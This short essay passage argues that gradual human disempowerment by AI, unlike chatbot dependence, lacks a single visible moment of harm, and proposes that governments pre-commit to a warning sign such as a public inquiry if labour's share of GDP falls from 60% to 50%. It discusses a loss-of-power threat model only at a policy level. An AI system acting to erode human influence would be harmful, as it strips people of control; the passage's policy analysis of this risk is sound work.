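Gradual disempowerment probably can't get attention the way chatbot dependence can, through a death traced to particular conversations and a particular company, because people won't lose their influence on any identifiable day. By the time the harm was obvious, its victims would have less power to demand a response. Governments would therefore have to agree on a warning sign in advance, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for an intelligence explosion. For example, they could promise a public inquiry if labour's share of GDP fell from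 60% to 50%.
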